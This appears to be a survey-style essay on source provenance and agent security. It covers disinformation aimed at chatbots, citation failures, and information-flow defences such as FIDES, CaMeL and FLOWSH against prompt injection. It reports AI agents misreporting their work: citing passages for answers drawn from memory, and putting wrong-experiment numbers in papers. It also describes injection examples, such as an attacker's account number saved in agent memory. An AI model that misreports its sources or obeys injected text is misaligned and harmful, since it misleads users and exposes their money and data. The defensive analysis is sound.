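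What a model says about how much it trusts a source is a poor guide to how it will behave. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) presented models with the same answers, labelled either as their own or as another assistant's. The models rated their "own" answers about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, but corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Schuster and colleagues found a larger mismatch in 38 of 195 comparisons, where a model favoured one kind of source when resolving a conflict but named the other kind as more credible when asked directly. Operators should therefore test models on conflicting documents.

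### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that it had asked ten leading chatbots about 15 of the network's false claims, and that they had repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was flooding the web with articles to influence AI models, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

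Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In their test of four chatbots, about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. They attributed these references mainly to data voids, topics on which searches find few reliable pages.

The two rates measure different things, because some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Its rate of one third is therefore a better estimate of how chatbots respond when pushed to repeat a false claim than of what an ordinary user sees. The lower figures do not rule out grooming, since the network's owners may be trying to influence models without much success.

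The two explanations can also work together. A data void lets the network's pages into the search results, and the experiments on repetition suggest that several copies of a claim will then sway the model more than a single copy would. The better results in the 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard are consistent with the data-void explanation, but that test used different claims, so it cannot show whether chatbots have improved since 2025.

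### How often AI answers cite the wrong page

Two large studies from 2025 measured how well AI products name their sources. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study for Columbia University's Tow Center, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries incorrectly, although the researchers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace.

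Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a better guide to everyday use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 percent of the answers. Both studies tested products that are now more than a year old.

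More precise citations can still fail to support a claim. *GenProve* (2026) examines models that tag their sentences with the source document and the sentence in it that they relied on. Some tags were correctly formatted and pointed to a sentence on the right topic, but that sentence did not contain the evidence. Software that checks only whether a citation exists would accept these tags.

### Cited but unused

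A citation can also mislead even when the cited passage agrees with the answer. A model may answer from what it learned in training, then attach a retrieved passage that happens to match. The reader will assume that the answer depends on the passage. If a regulator later lowers a recommended dose, the model may keep giving the old dose while citing the updated page.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests whether a model's answer comes from the retrieved passages or from memory. The researchers find a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. Suppose the passages say a drug was approved in 1998, and the researchers change the year to 1970. A model that now answers 1970 is using the passages, and one that still answers 1998 is relying on memory. They discard unclear cases, such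 as answers that give neither year.

| Model | Answers from memory | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

The number in each model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters. Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, probably because they store more information. The four models above 1.5B attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers from the passages, so a reader could not tell the two apart by looking for a citation.

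The rates depend on how the researchers edit the passages. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share was 4.6 percent when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may reject an absurd date in a passage it would have used if the date had been plausible. An earlier version of the test left the original date in some passage titles, which made the problem look about twice as large.

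In about a quarter of its records, the 14B model also reported both the edited value and the value it remembered, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. The researchers had not planned for this, but it is better for a user than silently choosing one value.

Developers often check citations by having a second model judge whether the passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such checks did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, so the check passes. This explains ordinary use well but not their experiment, in which they had edited the true value out of every passage. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the value they gave, compared with 96.5 percent of the passage-based answers that had citations.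 Searching the cited passage for that value would therefore have separated most of the answers.

The checking models missed contradictions between numbers, which better checkers could catch. But even a perfect checker could not tell that an answer came from memory when the unedited passage contains the same answer.

The researchers' best detector compares how likely the model is to produce the value with and without the passages. At most 45 percent of the answers it flagged came from memory. If a false alarm does as much harm as a missed case, flags are worthwhile only when more than half are correct. If a missed case is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 percent. The detector needs probabilities that providers of commercial models often do not reveal. The value swap requires only control of the retrieved text, so an operator could use it to audit almost any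 model.

### The right number from the wrong experiment

AI agents that run experiments and write papers have a similar problem with their own results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 papers that agents had written for a public benchmark. Of these, 158 were traceable to the right result, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 53 were unsupported. Six of the unsupported numbers appeared nowhere in the agent's files, while the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper, for example, reported an error of 0.045 that was actually the standard deviation from another run.

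An automated check that only searches the agent's files for the number fails, because the files contain so many numbers that nearly any value will turn up somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a rule-based checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. To guard against coincidence, it repeats the search with slightly different values. If the paper reports 0.4583 and the checker finds an equally good match for 0.4573, the original match is weak evidence.

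They compared both methods with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same evidence as the human annotators.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |
| Rule-based checker | 78 | 7 |

The rule-based checker misses half of the correct numbers, so a number it does not accept may well be correct. The language model finds nearly all of them but accepts far more wrong ones than the checker does. The two methods work best together. On claims the researchers had not used to tune the checker, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable.

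Working out where a number came from afterwards is harder than recording it at the time. Some agents already insert computed values into their papers automatically. If the software also stored the run and field each value came from, a reviewer would not need to search thousands of entries for it.

### Can a model point to its own evidence?

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked three models to list the sentences an answer was based on. They then asked the question again with only those sentences as the source text. If the answer changed, the list had left out something necessary.

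Across five collections of 500 questions each, the listed sentences reproduced the answer 74 percent of the time for GPT-4o, 65 percent for GPT-4o mini and 53 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. Only Gemini failed about half the time, although the paper describes "roughly half" of the models' evidence as unverifiable. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Their tool, BLIP, finds the evidence for an answer by experiment. It narrows the document to a few relevant blocks that still produce the same answer, then removes sentences until removing any remaining sentence would change the answer. The text left averaged 3 to 12 percent of the document, depending on the collection. Finding it cost slightly more than answering the original question, so the total cost roughly doubled.

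The result shows which sentences are enough for the model to give that answer. If the page is false, the model will reproduce a false answer just as reliably. A model that has memorized the answer may also give it when the sentences are barely relevant. Swapping a value in those sentences, as Abbas and colleagues do, would help reveal such memorization, so an auditor could run both tests.

### What software can record and what a model must judge

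These experiments suggest that the software around the model should record where information comes from wherever possible. The software can directly log which address it fetched and when, the result of the signature check, and which passages it placed in the prompt. A model that reconstructs these facts from text may get them wrong. *LaunderBench* (2026) asked 12 models to work out from a chain of reports who had witnessed an event and who had only heard about it. Some made no mistakes, but others labelled second-hand reports as first-hand testimony.

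A model can answer incorrectly even when its sources are accurately labelled. In a pilot with one small model, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) labelled each source and then added five summaries that contradicted the correct source. Correct answers fell from 45 to 32 out of 64. When software removed the summaries before the model could read them, the score stayed at 45. The pilot is weak evidence about larger models, but it is a reason to enforce important rules outside the model.

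The software can also handle part of the citing by giving each passage an identifier, letting the model cite only those identifiers, and filling in the address and publisher from its own records. The model then cannot invent a web address, but it can still cite the wrong passage.

Even with the summaries removed, the small model got 19 of the 64 questions wrong. A model or a person still has to judge whether a passage supports a particular sentence, whether two pages really conflict and whether a general statement applies to the user. Software can record that the regulator's 40 mg passage was in the prompt, but a model or a person has to decide whether that passage answers a question from someone with kidney disease, and the record should identify who or what made that decision.

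## How should a system act on each category?

A category is evidence about where content came from, and a system has to decide how much that evidence should change its answer or limit its actions. It may pass on a forged dosage notice if it ignores the categories, but rejecting everything unsigned would exclude most of the web.

### How much should a signature change belief?

Suppose a checker confirms the claimed publisher's signature on 5 percent of genuine items and on 0.05 percent of forgeries, perhaps because someone stole a key. A confirmed signature is then 100 times as common among genuine items as among forgeries (5 ÷ 0.05 = 100). Multiplying the prior odds that an item is genuine by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after the check.

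A missing signature has a ratio of 95 ÷ 99.95, or about 0.95, so it barely changes the odds that an item is genuine. If publishers signed 90 percent of genuine items, the ratio would be 10 ÷ 99.95, or about 0.1, and a missing signature would cut those odds to a tenth. The table shows both signing rates applied to a million items, of which 2 percent are forged.

| | Publishers sign 5% of genuine items | Publishers sign 90% of genuine items |
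|---|---|---|
| Genuine, signed | 49,000 | 882,000 |
| Forged, signed | 10 | 10 |
| Genuine, unsigned | 931,000 | 98,000 |
| Forged, unsigned | 19,990 | 19,990 |
| Forged share of unsigned items | 2.1% | 16.9% |

At the lower rate, an unsigned item is hardly more likely to be forged than an item nobody has examined. Actual signing rates are probably lower still, since IPTC found Content Credentials on only about half a percent of news images. So systems currently have no good reason to suspect a source just because it is unsigned or unknown. Even if publishers signed 90 percent of genuine items, five out of six unsigned items would be genuine, so a missing signature would be a reason to check an item but not to reject it.

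How suspicious a missing signature is depends on how often the claimed publisher itself signs its content. A system could keep a list of publishers that have promised to sign everything and treat a missing signature as suspicious only for them.

A valid signature from an unidentified key is much weaker evidence than one from an identified key that the name on the item is correct. If signatures from unidentified keys were equally common on genuine items and forgeries, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and finding one would not change the odds that the item is genuine.

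These ratios concern only whether an item is genuine, so the system also needs an estimate of how often that publisher is right.

### Answers that depend on several sources

Suppose someone asks how many tablets of a drug they can take in a day. The regulator's verified notice gives a maximum of 40 mg, and an unverified pharmacy page lists each tablet as 20 mg. The answer, two tablets, depends on both facts.

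If the notice has a 98 percent chance of being right and the pharmacy page has an 80 percent chance, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.98 × 0.80, or about 78 percent. This chance cannot exceed 80 percent, however reliable the notice is. An answer is therefore no better supported than the weakest source it depends on, and is usually somewhat less well supported.

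Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proves a related result for chains of AI agents. If nobody can verify that an agent in the middle of a chain ran the computation it declared, verification also fails for every agent after it, however carefully the later steps are checked. The remedy is to replace the unverifiable step, for example by getting the tablet's strength from the manufacturer's leaflet.

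Agreement between sources can also help. Suppose a second pharmacy page also gives 20 mg. An independent page would do so 80 percent of the time if the figure is right, and 10 percent of the time if it is wrong. The ratio is 8, so the odds on 20 mg rise from 4:1 to 32:1. But if the second pharmacy copied the first, its page would give 20 mg whether or not the figure was right. The ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 4:1.

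| Second page | Chance that the tablet is 20 mg | Chance that both facts are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 78% |
| Independent | 97% | 95% |
| Equally likely to be independent or a copy | 87% | 85% |
| Copy of the first | 80% | 78% |

A 50% chance of copying is enough to remove more than half of the benefit. The error also grows quickly with the number of pages. A system that mistook ten copies for ten independent pages would put the odds on 20 mg at more than four billion to one, when the correct odds were still 4 to 1.

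Identical wording, a shared unusual mistake or a link to the same original all suggest copying. Their absence proves little, because two pharmacies may have taken the figure from one supplier's database and worded it differently. Verifying both pharmacies would show only that they are different organisations, not that they obtained the figure independently.

When two pages agree on a figure, the figure becomes more credible. Their agreement doesn't confirm who wrote either page, so both sources remain unverified. A system should record the figure's credibility separately from whether its sources are verified. Otherwise, it could treat a popular rumour as a verified publication.

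### Labels that the model cannot override

A system can get these estimates right and still act badly if an injected instruction takes control of the model. Developers can guard against this with information-flow control, in which software outside the model labels data, tracks what the data influences and checks the labels before each action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, FIDES, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Tools attach two labels to the data they return. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

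The software then applies two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. Operators can require both rules for a tool or accept either one.

"Trusted" here is a label that controls what data may cause. It is separate from the category, such as "verified", which describes what a checker knows about the data's source. In their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark could write to it. The text of an email would be untrusted under this rule even if the sender's identity were beyond doubt.

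In a simple version of the scheme, reading one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted and blocks most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable, so that the model planning the task sees only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides their text in a variable.
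2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers yes or no to whether it contains a request.
3. The planning model sees that answer and decides whether to continue.
4. The separate model extracts the date and participants into another variable.
5. The calendar tool receives the contents of that variable, which the planning model never reads.

The yes-or-no answer comes from untrusted text, but it is too short to contain an instruction, so the operator may allow the agent to act on it. The answer can still be wrong. An email could cause the separate model to report a meeting that nobody requested, or to return an empty summary. The labels limit which actions a text can trigger, but they do not make its information reliable.

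CaMeL, also from 2025, fixes the plan earlier. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains that one model turns the user's request into a program before the system reads any outside data, and a second model interprets untrusted text but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, so a payment tool's policy could require the account number to come from a particular source. Such policies can make finer distinctions than two labels can, but someone has to write a correct one for each tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can reveal a variable to the planning model and accept tighter restrictions afterwards.

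Girrens and Wang's SPA, a newer system, keeps the labels in the agent's memory. In their example, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including a bank account number that belongs to an attacker. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. A filter for injected commands would miss the account number because it contains no instruction. But the saved label still marks the number as untrusted, so the software can block the payment.

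*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the command line, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. Its software watches which files a command opens and which websites it contacts. It holds changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the computer.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent using GPT-4o, 21 times against FIDES without its rules, and never against FIDES with them. The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

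| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Same agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Hiding untrusted text let FIDES complete some of the tasks that the rules had blocked, but it still completed far fewer than the unprotected agent. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Others happened because GPT-4o used the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

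Better models still complete fewer tasks when policies are enforced. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reran CaMeL on the Slack tasks with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The models completed 13 to 17 of the 21 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. The paper's own system, ELBA, completed 14 to 18 without policies and 8 to 10 with them. ELBA's agents write programs that must pass a type check before they run, and they can write new ones after seeing data, which makes the system more flexible than CaMeL but about three times slower. SPA's rules also cut completion on AgentDojo from 53 to 29 percent.

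In a separate test against stronger attacks, ELBA resisted every injection with policies and between 58 and 85 percent of them without policies, depending on the model.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. Companies usually require a person to approve each consequential action by an unprotected agent, such as making a payment or deleting a file. The researchers therefore counted the tasks that an agent using o3-mini could finish securely with no human help.

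| Agent | Tasks completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval needed for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

Measured this way, labels let an agent do more on its own. PRUDENTIA, the researchers' own system, does best because it gives the model information about the rules, so the model can take them into account when planning. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The risk is that the user endorses everything in the email, including an instruction they overlooked. The endorsement request is therefore a good place to show the user the source's category.

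Fewer requests may also mean better decisions. Kim and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approve about 93 percent of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. In tests with GPT-6.2 Sol on everyday office tasks, FLOWSH needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that requested approval for everything it could not guarantee. FLOWSH completed 88 percent of the runs, and the sandbox completed 96 percent. The approver in these tests never made a mistake.

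With nobody available to approve anything, FLOWSH's results depended on what the task required.

| Data the task needed | Runs completed without approvals |
|---|---|
| Trusted only | 18 of 18 |
| Untrusted, all public | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted, some confidential | 6 of 27 |

The difficulty therefore came from combining untrusted and confidential data, not from reading untrusted data alone. Under these rules, an agent can freely read strangers' web pages if it has no secrets to leak and no protected files to overwrite. With the ideal approver, the agent completed 21 of the 27 runs in the last row.

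Labels can also accumulate until they block almost everything, a problem called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents passing labelled data, without language models. Restrictions spread less when only a few agents held the sensitive tools, and when agents could communicate directly, because fewer agents then handled data they did not need. Using more agents also helped, but the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and twenty have 190.

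Even the best arrangement did not stop the creep, partly because no label in the simulation can be relaxed. In practice, somebody has to decide when to relax one. A confirmed source can support that decision but should not trigger it automatically.

### Can a tool describe its own risks?

Information-flow control needs initial labels, and one possible source is the tool itself. The Model Context Protocol lets the server that provides a tool attach four hints about the tool's behaviour. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol Blog explains how client software, which connects the AI system to the server, can use these hints.

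| Hint | Meaning | Assumed if missing | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the request for confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | Yes | Warn the user |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside systems | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

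The assumptions are cautious, so a server gains nothing by leaving the hints out, but a malicious server could mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. When developers discussed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers altogether. Under the specification, clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each client decides how much weight to give them.

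Verifying a server's identity lets a company recognise its own servers and rely on their hints, but an unfamiliar server can still give false hints after its identity is confirmed. The blog therefore recommends using hints to improve prompts and warnings, and relying on network controls and sandboxes for firm guarantees.

A hint can also be truthful and still not reveal the danger, because risk depends on which tools an agent combines. The programmer Simon Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the agent can also post to a website. FLOWSH's results follow the same pattern.

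GitHub and OpenAI employees have drafted SEP-1913, a proposal to label the data a tool returns as well as the tool itself. A summary in the discussion of SEP-1862, a related proposal, lists fields for sensitive data, private data, outside content, signs of malicious activity and attribution. A search tool could label each result separately, so that one stranger's post would not change the label on a whole page of company documents. The labels would persist as an agent worked. This would help a client stop private data from reaching an outside tool, but it could also cause label creep.

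The server would still write the labels, so the objection about lying applies to them too. An honest email server could usefully mark every message as outside content, but a dishonest one could mark its own injected instructions as safe. Clients can reduce the risk by accepting labels from any server if they add restrictions, but only from trusted servers if they remove them.

SEP-1913 does not appear to be part of the protocol yet. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) lists it as a draft and leaves open whether labels on tool results belong in the protocol at all. The group behind the charter can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. In July, *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced a major release whose main changes concerned connections, caching and authorisation. The draft's list of fields may also change.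 In kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, a proposed toolkit for the draft, the fields include the destination of data and the severity of an action's outcome.

In August, Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) made agent identity one of five priorities, so that servers can recognise the agents that call them. Identifying the caller would not establish whether a tool's description of itself is true.

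### Why a verified source still cannot give orders

AI developers also set rules for the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. It allows Claude to trust a well-established tool more than a poor website, but only when deciding what to believe. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, likewise gave instructions in quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default.

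An author whose identity has been verified still has no authority over the user's affairs, however well they know the subject. Suppose a regulator tells doctors, on a verified page, to report a side effect of a drug within 15 days. If a doctor asks about the drug, an assistant should mention the deadline. It should not search the doctor's patient records and file a report, because the doctor has not asked for one.

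The rule also limits the damage when verification is misleading. Strangers have hijacked official domains and posted comments on genuine sites. If verified pages could command AI systems, an attacker could use either route to control the agents that read the page, as well as to misinform them.

Users often want an agent to follow written instructions, such as an installation guide, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that conservative restrictions can prevent this legitimate use. A user can allow it by giving the document some of their own authority. If a user says, "Install this program by following the guide on the maker's website," the agent may carry out the installation steps. Verification then matters because it shows whether the agent has found the guide the user meant. The permission still covers only the installation, so a line in the guide telling the agent to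 upload the user's passwords has no authority.

### Matching the response to the stakes

The right response to information in a given category can vary with how much harm a mistake would do. In the table, a low-stakes use might be suggesting a museum, and a high-stakes use might be advising on a dose or making a payment.

| Result | Low-stakes use | High-stakes use | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Use it and name the source | Use it if the source is competent on the subject, after checking the date and context | The identity is confirmed, but the content may be wrong or out of date |
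| Attested | Use it, and say that the signer is unidentified | Find out who holds the key before relying on the name | The text is intact, but anyone can create a key |
| Unverified | Use it, and say who appears to have published it | Fetch the original or find independent support; otherwise tell the user that the source is unconfirmed | Most honest web content has no stronger evidence of origin |
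| Unknown | Use it as a lead, and say that it names no source | Do not act on it alone; search for the original | There is no track record to judge, but also no sign of forgery |
| Failed check | Do not credit the claimed source; try a fresh copy | Pause any action that depends on it, fetch a fresh copy, and ask a person if the mismatch remains | The cause may be forgery or harmless damage |

A stricter rule would be simpler, but it would discard much good information. In the example of a million items, a system that accepted only confirmed signatures would reject 931,000 genuine items to avoid 19,990 forgeries, or about 47 genuine items for each forgery. Accepting pages that the system has verified through a secure connection would recover many of them. The genuine items still rejected would come disproportionately from small publishers and from people who cannot safely identify themselves.

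Whether a system should use unverified information depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose an unverified page is right 90 percent of the time, and a correct answer is worth 1 unit to the user. If a wrong answer does 5 units of harm, using the page gains the user 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 units on average. If a wrong answer does 20 units of harm, using the page loses the user 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 units on average, and the page would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time to be worth using.

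Even then, the system can describe what the page says, explain that nobody has confirmed who wrote it, and suggest asking a pharmacist. If it withholds the page instead, someone asking about a dose may guess, or find the same page without any warning about its source.

A warning is less useful for an action than for a report, because an action such as a payment to the wrong account may be irreversible. Systems should therefore be stricter about what information may trigger an action than about what they may read and report.
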